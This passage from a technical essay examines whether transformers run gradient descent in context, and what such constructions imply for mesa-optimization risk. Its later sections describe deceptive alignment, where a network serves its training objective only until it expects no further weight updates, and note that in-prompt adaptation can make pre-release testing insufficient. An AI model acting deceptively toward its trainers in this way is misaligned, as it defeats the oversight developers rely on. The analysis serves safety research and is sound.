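In another experiment, Shen and colleagues tracked the language model GPT-J over part of its training. Its in-context accuracy on AGNews hardly changed, while its weights changed steadily. They conclude that in-context learning works with a family of weight settings, so a proof about one setting is not enough to explain it. They are right, but many different weight settings can implement the same gradient step, so the changing weights are not evidence against gradient descent.

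### Two studies from 2026

A more direct test would give a pretrained language model regression problems and compare its predictions with those of known algorithms. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes such a test on TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. The plan was to compare TinyLlama's squared error on linear problems with the errors of one gradient step and of GD++, and then to try sine waves, but the paper reports no result. It reports how well commercial GPT and Gemini models classify points from examples, but doesn't compare these models with gradient descent.

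Similar errors would not have been enough to identify TinyLlama's algorithm. A large error would also have been hard to interpret, because the model has to read each number as text before calculating with it. It might fail at that stage even if it could run gradient descent on suitable vectors.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, combined a new construction with measurements on pretrained models. They studied prompts that contain several earlier answers to the same question, each with a score, and ask for an answer that would score higher. In their construction, a linear-attention layer uses the scores as attention weights and vectors representing the answers as values. It adds

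(η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

to the query's vector, where yᵢ represents an answer and rᵢ is its score. This resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that changes the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. The two updates are exactly equal only in a simplified model, and only if the scores average zero. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the construction as an existence result and don't claim that pretrained models use its exact weights.

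The resemblance is weaker with softmax attention. Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 3. Subtracting the average gives −1 and 1, so REINFORCE moves the model away from the first answer and toward the second. Softmax turns the original scores into weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, so the layer still moves slightly toward the worse answer.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this account on five open models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much the prompt raised the probability of each answer it contained. On reading and mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between this change and the answer's score ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. On the reading task, the average correlation was 0.63 when the prompt gave the scores as decimals and 0.06 when it left them out, so the models used the scores.

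They also found attention heads whose attention followed the scores closely. Halving the output of these heads reduced the correlation by 31% to 42%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads reduced it by at most 4%. In a separate comparison, they finetuned each model with one REINFORCE step on the same answers. Prompting and finetuning changed the answers' probabilities in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.45 for every model and task.

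This is better evidence than the similarity scores of Dai and colleagues because it includes interventions on specific parts of the models. But most of it supports only the broad conclusion that the models favor high-scoring answers and that certain heads help them do so. A model that simply followed the instruction and imitated the best answers would behave much the same way.

Kaneko and Baldwin also found that each answer's effect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of answers, as their construction predicts. Many other mechanisms would produce the same scaling, since softmax attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens. A sharper test would be whether including a below-average answer in the prompt makes that answer less likely. REINFORCE with centered scores would have this effect, but imitating the better answers might not.

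### Rewriting the prompt as a weight change

A more recent version of the implicit-finetuning idea keeps the softmax. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer block responds to a prompt exactly as it would respond to the query alone after a particular change to the MLP's weights.

The proof is short. Let g be the vector that the MLP receives for the query when the examples are in the prompt, and f the vector that it would receive without them. The MLP's first weight matrix, W, turns g into Wg. To get the same result from f, we can add to W the matrix

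ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

Here fᵀ is f written as a row, and ‖f‖² is its squared length. Multiplying ΔW by f gives W(g − f), so (W + ΔW)f equals Wg. The rest of the MLP receives the same input in both cases and gives the same output. ΔW is one column times one row, so it has rank one.

Suppose W is the single row (2, 1), f is (1, 1) and g is (3, 2). The first layer then gives 8 with the examples and 3 without them. Adding 2.5 to both weights changes W to (4.5, 3.5), and the layer then gives 8 without the examples too.

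*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position, to later blocks, and to the usual arrangement of skip connections and layer normalization. The skip connections also require a change to the biases in the MLP's last layer. The identity in the paper's general formula holds for any g and any nonzero f, wherever the two vectors come from. If we replaced g with random numbers, a rank-one weight change would still have exactly the same effect.

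The identity therefore can't show whether a network learns from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues state that it holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and for any weights, including those before training. They also explain that the hardware never performs the equivalent computation with changed weights. When they checked the identity in a ten-layer network, the two sides agreed to about one part in a million. This confirms that rounding error is small, but a network that had learned nothing would also pass the check.

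Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. Any sequence of changes can be written this way if each step can have its own loss. Suppose a number w goes from 3 to 7 and then to 5. With a learning rate of 1, that is one step of gradient descent on the loss −4w, then one on the loss 2w. We could describe the daily price of wheat in the same way, but we would learn nothing about wheat, because we would be choosing each loss to fit a change we had already seen.

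Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form follows algebraically from adding up the changes. To show that a network really optimizes something, we would need a loss we could specify without first looking at the steps. Squared error on the examples is such a loss, so Proposition 1 establishes more than the identity does.

The weight change also depends on the query, since both f and g do, so the answers don't come from a single updated model as they would in ordinary gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace these separate changes with a single one fitted to many queries. In a one-layer regression network, the single change also worked well on new queries when it was fitted to enough queries. This result is more informative than the identity, because algebra alone doesn't guarantee that one weight change will work for many queries.

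Two other results in the paper go beyond the identity. For a particular choice of linear-attention weights, the implicit change equals one gradient step on the squared error. The paper describes this as an existence proof, like the earlier constructions. In a trained regression network, the implicit changes pointed in a similar direction to the updates from finetuning and lowered the error similarly. But Deutch and colleagues show that such similarities mean little until we know how an untrained network would score. The regression network was also not trained on text.

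### Layers with a built-in optimizer

Some recent architectures have layers that contain an optimizer by design, so there is no need to infer one from the network's behavior. These layers keep a small linear model, Φ, in their activations and update it at every token, training it to predict values from their corresponding keys. To produce its output, the layer applies Φ to the current query.

Linear attention has the simplest update. At each token it adds the product of the value v and the key k to Φ. This is a gradient step on the loss −v·Φk, but that loss has no minimum, so Φ can keep growing even after it predicts v correctly. DeltaNet uses the delta rule instead, which takes one gradient step on the squared error for the newest token:

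Φ → Φ − β(Φk − v)kᵀ

The number β is the learning rate. If Φ already predicts v correctly, the rule leaves Φ unchanged. Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that lets older information fade.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, built language models around the Mesa layer, which at every token finds the Φ that minimizes the squared error over all the tokens so far, plus a penalty on large coefficients. Older tokens can count for less. The layer keeps two running sums, one of values times keys and one of keys times keys. These contain everything needed to solve the least-squares problem, so the layer doesn't store all the tokens.

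To compare the three updates on the toy prompt, we use 1 and 2 as keys, 3 and 6 as values, and 4 as the query. The table assumes that Φ starts at zero, β is 0.2, and the Mesa layer's penalty is negligible.

| Layer | Φ after the first example | Φ after the second example | Output for the query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Delta rule | 0.6 | 2.52 | 10.08 |
| Mesa layer | 3 | 3 | 12 |

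The Mesa layer computes its output with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations. Its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of iterations, and a stopping rule lets it use more iterations for some tokens than for others. With zero iterations, the layer becomes gated linear attention.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on text. They also trained comparison models with the same overall architecture but a different layer for combining information across tokens. At all three sizes, the MesaNets predicted held-out text better than the standard transformers and the models with DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet layers. They were worse than the transformers at recalling specific information from the prompt.

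Because only one type of layer differs, the comparison is good evidence that solving the regression more completely helps these models predict text. It also shows that in-prompt regression can be useful outside artificial regression tasks. But it doesn't show that standard transformers learn to do such regression. Without a built-in solver, they came close to the MesaNet in predicting text and did better at recall, and they may use quite different methods.

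Unlike the weight changes of Dherin and colleagues, the built-in optimizer actually runs. A programmer can print Φ, count the solver's iterations, or stop the solver early and measure the effect. But the optimizer's presence is not evidence about what training tends to find, because the layer solves a regression at every token even when its key, query and value matrices are still random.

The layer's regression always fits values to keys, but the trained matrices determine which properties of a token become its key and which become its value. One head might learn to associate names with the words that follow them, while another might use features that have no obvious meaning. Training also adjusts the gates that control how strongly each token counts and how quickly older ones fade. Researchers can tell from the code alone that the network contains an optimizer and what form its loss takes,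 but they would have to interpret the trained weights and activations to find out what the optimizer is modeling.

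## What the constructions contribute to arguments about mesa-optimization risk

Safety researchers worried about learned optimizers before the weight constructions of 2022, and they mostly had planning in mind. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a network that predicts the results of possible plans and looks for ones that lead to a desired outcome. An attention layer that fits a line to the numbers in its prompt does no such planning. Whether it is evidence about mesa-optimization risk depends on how we define an optimizer and which step of the argument is in doubt.

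### The 2019 definition and the reasons behind it

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A trained network that meets this definition is a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

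The base objective is the one used in training, such as average prediction error, and the mesa-objective is the one the network's own search uses. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, and training affects it only by favoring weights that give good outputs.

One reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that a search at run time can handle situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. Training has a budget of P units of optimization, and the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that does x units of optimization for itself costs f(x), and training divides the rest of the budget among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

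(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 100 units of optimization power and uses f(x) = x² of them to build an inner optimizer of power x. It uses the rest to tune the network's behavior in advance for N kinds of situation. When N is 2, the best x is 1, so nearly all the units go to tuning in advance. When N is 20, the best x is 10, and all the units go to building the inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this model makes questionable assumptions, but it fits regression prompts well. Every prompt has a new rule, so N is practically unlimited, and a network can do well only by fitting the rule at run time.

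Another reason is compression. A list of every turn in a large maze is longer than a program that can solve any maze. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce the general maze solver even when the training data contain only one maze.

There are also reasons to doubt that training will produce mesa-optimizers. Simple rules are enough for some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe. Training improves a network gradually, and a partial optimizer may be useless, so training might never reach a complete one. A limit on computation at run time favors answers worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and wrote that 2019 systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

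### Five premises

An argument that leads from inner optimizers to serious harm needs at least five premises:

1. A network can run an optimizer in its forward pass.
2. Realistic training produces such a network.
3. The optimizer's objective concerns outcomes in the world.
4. That objective differs from the one the developers intended.
5. The system is capable enough for the difference to matter.

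| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A network can run an optimizer | Weight constructions | They fit models to data and don't plan actions |
| Training produces one | Training theorems, small networks, tests on language models | The language-model results are indirect |
| The objective concerns the world | None of the work on in-prompt gradient descent | The known objectives measure fit to the prompt |
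| The objective differs from the intended one | Mild mismatches in regression networks | None involves a harmful goal |
| The system is capable enough | Tests of what whole systems can do | Constructions only bound the cost of an optimizer |

A construction establishes at most the first premise. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 80% sure of that premise and gave the whole argument a 4% chance of being right should now give it 5%.

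Ahn and colleagues presented their theorems as a step from the first premise, about what transformers can express, toward the second, about what they learn. But regression training makes an inner learner unusually likely, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* describes in-context learning in such experiments as "forced". The paper's own experiments on sequences are closer to how developers train language models, though those networks also had a hidden rule to fit.

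The evidence does not extend to the third premise. Squared error on the examples in a prompt doesn't depend on anything that happens after the network gives its answer. One of the most dangerous possibilities that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a network serves the base objective only until it expects no more changes to its weights. Such a network would need an objective that extends across many weight updates, some understanding of its own training, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. The objective in Proposition 1 covers a single prompt, so it can't meet the first condition.

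For the fourth premise, Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things and, in a new maze, skillfully navigate to red objects that aren't doors. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* contains a harmless case with a similar structure. After training on sequences, the networks received regression prompts in which inputs and targets alternate. The inner objective covers every pair of neighboring elements, which is right for a sequence but wrong for these prompts.

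In the toy prompt, written as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, the objective would include the pairs we want (1 with 3 and 2 with 6), but also 3 with 2 and 6 with 4. Least squares on all four pairs gives a coefficient of 0.9 and predicts 3.6 instead of 12. In the experiments, the inputs were random vectors with an average of zero, so the unwanted pairs tended to cancel out. Even so, the error rose briefly before it fell, and the final predictions were worse than they could have been. Adding a specially trained separator token between the pairs improved the predictions considerably.

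When inputs are much larger than in training, a linear layer trained on regression still takes a gradient step on squared error, but the step is far too long. Keeping the objective while losing competence is the reverse of the failure that worries Hubinger and colleagues, in which a network remains competent on new inputs but doesn't optimize for the intended objective.

### The exchange of 2022

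A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, summarized the work of von Oswald and colleagues, and readers argued in the comments about what the results meant for safety.

A commenter called davidad described the results as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Davidad was addressing the argument that an inner optimization algorithm is probably not an efficient structure or one that training favors. A trained network that runs such an algorithm is direct evidence against that argument. Davidad accepted that these networks optimize only the fit to their prompts, and that the results don't address a separate argument that training won't favor optimizers with goals in the world. Davidad predicted that someone would find optimizers with such goals in Decision Transformers, which choose actions based on past actions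 and rewards.

That reply rests on trained networks, so it goes beyond an existence proof. The results refute the claim that training never favors an inner optimizer, but they leave open how often it does on tasks that don't force the network to fit a model. The general idea was not new. The post grouped the paper with earlier work such as RL², a reinforcement-learning system that adapts to new tasks through its activations, and Hubinger and colleagues had already said in 2019 that research of this kind seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The post's author found the mechanism the more interesting part of the new paper.

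Another commenter replied that most functions are safe to optimize. A network that minimizes (x² − 2)², for example, just finds a square root of 2. The usual worries, such as a system seeking power as a means to its goal, apply only if the objective depends on the real-world consequences of the output. Someone else objected to reserving the word "optimizer" for power-seeking systems, since ordinary training by gradient descent would then not qualify. The two mostly disagreed about the word. Both accepted that the paper gave no direct evidence of power-seeking systems. The paper could still change the minds of people who had dismissed such systems because they thought neural networks couldn't run any optimizer.

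A commenter called nostalgebraist objected to the word for a different reason. Some programs can differentiate any function we give them, while others compute one fixed function that happens to be a derivative. A program that doubles its input is the second kind, because 2x is the derivative of x². It contains no representation of x², and we can't redirect it to another function. Nostalgebraist argued that the trained transformers are also the second kind, because they compute the gradient step for squared error and we can't switch them to absolute error. If that is enough to make a program an optimizer, every program is one, since we can always find some function that its output maximizes.

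The last step of this objection is too strong. For an arbitrary program, we would have to choose the function it optimizes after seeing what it does. With Proposition 1, we can write down the squared error in advance, and each layer lowers it on every prompt where it isn't already at its minimum, given a suitable learning rate. Few programs would do this for a loss chosen beforehand. But the objection's main point still holds, because the objective is built into the weights and the layer doesn't store it separately.

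### One layer, clause by clause

The definition has three parts: a search space, a search and an explicit objective. The one-layer construction meets them to different degrees.

The search space would be the set of linear rules, one for each setting of the coefficients W. A linear rule is a policy for answering queries, so it fits the definition's examples well enough. But the layer never stores W, so we infer the rule from the changed targets.

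A single layer does little searching. In the worked example, it takes one step from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5) and stops, without comparing the result with any other candidate. But gradient descent in general doesn't compare many candidates either, and Hubinger and colleagues still count ordinary training as a search because it moves through the possible parameters and improves them. A stack of layers fits that description better than one layer, since each step starts from the errors the previous one left.

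The explicit objective is the hardest part to find. In the worked example, the squared loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.31, but neither number appears in the activations. The layer computes the error on each example and combines the errors into a step. On a strict reading, it therefore has no explicit objective, and adding more layers doesn't change this. But a training program can also calculate gradients without ever calculating the loss, and few people would deny that it is an optimizer. On a looser reading, the value matrix represents the objective, because it determines what counts as an error.

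A one-layer network is a mesa-optimizer only if a single step counts as a search and a formula for errors counts as an explicit objective. It is quite unlike a bottle cap, which holds water in without running any optimization, because the network computes a new fit for every prompt. The 2019 paper doesn't settle whether such a network qualifies, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general, precise definition of an optimizer.

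### How much may change before it is a new circuit

A retargetable optimizer is one whose objective can be changed while its search procedure stays the same. The 2019 definition doesn't require this, but the LessWrong post calls the requirement sensible and considers how it would apply in practice. A circuit might qualify if a prompt could switch it between minimizing squared error, absolute error and the largest single error. It might also qualify if no prompt could do this but changing one number inside the network could. Changing enough of the circuit, however, would amount to building a new one instead of retargeting the old one, and the post suggests that there is probably no clear cutoff.

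The worked example supports that suspicion, since even the one-layer construction is retargetable to some extent. If each token carried a second target, z, next to y, moving one entry of the value matrix would make the layer fit z instead, and the keys, queries and output projection could stay the same.

Switching to absolute error is harder because the gradient then depends only on the sign of each error. In the worked example, the step becomes (0.5, −0.5), and the prediction for the query is 0 instead of 0.5. No setting of the four matrices can compute this step on every prompt, because a linear-attention layer only adds and multiplies, and a fixed number of additions and multiplications can't give the sign of an arbitrary number. An MLP placed before the attention layer could closely approximate the sign of each error, and the same attention head could then take the step, so the network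 would implement the objective in the MLP and the search in the head.

Some constructions tie the objective more tightly to the architecture. In Zhang and Cao's classification layer, the softmax produces the exponentials in the gradient of their loss. Using a different loss would generally require replacing or undoing the softmax, which is a much bigger change than moving one entry.

One way to measure retargetability is to compare how much further training a network needs before it optimizes something else with how much training a new network would need from scratch. The post's author pointed to a similar definition of a capability, on which a model has a capability if a little tuning brings it out.

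Later constructions come close to a circuit whose objective changes with the prompt. The network by Bai and colleagues does logistic regression when all the targets are 0 or 1 and least squares otherwise, so its loss depends on the prompt. But it switches between two routines, each with a fixed objective.

In *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a single softmax head can compute f(w·x − y) to any desired accuracy, for any function f with a continuous derivative. This covers many losses, because the gradient of a loss on one example is the derivative of the loss, evaluated at the error w·x − y, times the input x. For squared error, f returns the error itself, and for a smoothed version of absolute error, it levels off near 1 and −1. Changing the objective in this construction still requires changing the weights. In their other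 construction, the weights stay fixed and the prompt selects the algorithm. *DeepThink* (2026) describes the result more narrowly, as approximate emulation of a finite library of algorithms chosen in advance. A follow-up, *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, extends it to a broad class of continuous functions, with prompts that work like programs and can be combined.

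These results weaken the objection that optimizers in a forward pass must have a hard-coded objective. They are also constructions, so they bear on the first premise but not on what training produces. A transformer that runs whatever algorithm its prompt describes is more like a computer than a mesa-optimizer with its own goals, because whoever writes the prompt chooses what it optimizes.

Retargetability is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a system is. A chess program's evaluation of positions could be so mixed into its search code that giving it another goal would be hard, yet it would still search for winning moves. Likewise, a system with a harmful objective is still dangerous when that objective is hard to change. Retargetability is more useful for predicting how a system might fail, because if the search and the objective are separate, new training or a new setting could change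 the objective without weakening the search.

### Legitimate uses of a construction

The constructions are most directly useful against claims that something is impossible. Proposition 1 shows that a deployed language model may still be able to learn something new even though its weights no longer change. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* points out that a model could therefore adapt as it reads and behave in a new way by the end of a long prompt. So fixed weights don't guarantee that testing a model before release is enough to know how it will behave. Ruling out this kind of adaptation in a given model requires evidence about that model.

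Constructions also put an upper bound on how many parameters an inner optimizer needs. The same paper notes that an inner learner trained on arbitrary input seems worrying, but that the concern had felt minor because the known constructions were so inefficient. Simulating the training of a single linear layer took tens of millions of parameters, and larger inner models would require trillions. The paper's design uses fewer than 2 billion parameters to fine-tune a 125-million-parameter transformer inside one forward pass, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

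The design saves parameters in several ways. It places the small model's weights in extra embeddings before the text, because the large model can't overwrite its own weights. It ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores, and it updates only the small model's value matrices. These approximations reduce accuracy only slightly. In one test on Wikipedia text, the small model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, fell from 25.6 to 25.1, compared with 24.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Each further step of fine-tuning adds layers, so the researchers tried no more than three steps.

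An argument that inner training would always require too many resources therefore needs revising. The upper bound applies to a modified transformer in which the training tokens can attend to each other in both directions, and the researchers acknowledge that it gives limited insight into existing pretrained models. Safety arguments can also use lower bounds, such as those of Gatmiry and colleagues, which hold regardless of how a network was trained.

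Experimenters can also use a construction to decide what to test in trained networks. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* proposes that the early copying layer needs a sharp softmax and that the later layers work like linear attention. The researchers tested this by replacing one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors were large enough, the replacement worked well for every layer except the first. A rival account based on induction heads would require a sharp softmax in the later layers too. The result therefore counts against that account for these networks, though it doesn't show that the later layers run an optimizer.

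The success of another prediction in the paper is weaker evidence that trained transformers approximate least squares. The researchers reasoned that if they do, adding a Mesa layer should improve them. Networks with one softmax layer and one Mesa layer did outperform standard networks with seven layers. But least squares is a very good method for these sequences, so an exact solver would probably have helped whatever the standard networks were doing.

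Finally, constructions can serve as test cases for interpretability tools. A tool's mistakes on a trained network are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer. With a hand-written network, the researcher knows the algorithm and the purpose of every weight. In a fair test, the researcher would first disguise the weights, for example by rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, so that a tool couldn't succeed by looking for blocks of zeros. To measure false alarms, the researcher would also test the tool on networks that run other algorithms on the same prompts and on networks with random weights, like the one Deutch and colleagues used. Trained networks are messier than hand-written ones, so failing this test would be more informative than passing it.

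### Whether simplicity favors the construction

One could argue that the short construction in Proposition 1 is also evidence about training, because training favors simple solutions and so should tend to find it. Hubinger and colleagues offer some support for this argument. They expect almost every training method to favor simplicity, and they regard an optimizer as a compressed form of a complicated policy.

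Trained networks offer some support too. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* reports that in deep linear-attention networks, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head with little effect on the predictions. Training had evidently found weights with a short description. But the researchers could not match this description exactly to their own theoretical construction, and they found it difficult to interpret as an optimizer. The weights were probably this simple largely because the hidden rules in the data were random rotations and reflections, which treat every direction alike.

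A bias toward simplicity also matters mainly when solutions perform about equally well. Predicting the average of the targets is simpler than taking a gradient step but less accurate, so training moves away from it. For the same reason, the deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained learned something more complicated than plain gradient descent, with a lower error. Whether Proposition 1 is the simplest good solution depends on the network, the data and the available alternatives, so it can't be inferred from the shortness of the proof.

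A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and this limit on computation may work against inner optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues mention a speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. But a single attention layer, the shallowest possible attention network, can implement a gradient step. Anyone who counts that step as mesa-optimization has some reason to doubt the conjecture or to limit it to richer kinds of search.

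Even a sound argument from simplicity would apply to fitting a linear model, not to the third premise. To pursue an outcome in the world, a network needs some way to predict the effects of its outputs and to score them, and Proposition 1 contains neither. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a different route to such an optimizer. Humans often act as optimizers, so a network that learns to predict human behavior may develop machinery for reasoning about goals and then reuse it. That argument may well apply to models trained on human text, but the constructions add nothing to it.

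### From existence to danger, and from absence to safety

The most common overreach is to treat an existence proof as an estimate of likelihood. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues offers human evolution as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and this example covers more of the argument than Proposition 1 does. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced humans, who make plans and sometimes decide not to have children. Humans are optimizers with goals in the world, and those goals differ from what evolution selected for. The example shows that a selection process can have this result, but we can't infer from one case how often training a neural network would.

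A related mistake is to infer from the word "mesa-optimizer" that a network has bad goals. Von Oswald and colleagues used the term for networks that reduce squared error on a list of numbers, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* uses it to emphasize that the optimizer comes from training rather than the network's design. Both uses are defensible under a loose reading of the 2019 definition. But the dangers that Hubinger and colleagues describe depend on the optimizer's objective, so a reader who treats these networks as evidence of those dangers has skipped the third and fourth premises.

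The fact that researchers haven't found gradient descent in language models also doesn't show that the models are safe. Tests such as those of Shen and colleagues check for a particular learning algorithm. A network that planned by comparing the likely results of several actions could fail every such test, because planning this way doesn't require fitting a linear model to the examples in the prompt.

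The search could also extend over many forward passes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system that can save and recall intermediate results has more time to run a complex optimization. A language model does something similar when it writes out its reasoning and reads it back. It could therefore propose plans, criticize them and choose one in text, even if no single forward pass contained an optimizer.

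A dangerous system may not need an inner search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but note that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. A model with a large collection of learned habits might push toward the same harmful outcome in many situations without ever comparing alternatives. Evidence against gradient descent in the forward pass would not make such a model less likely.
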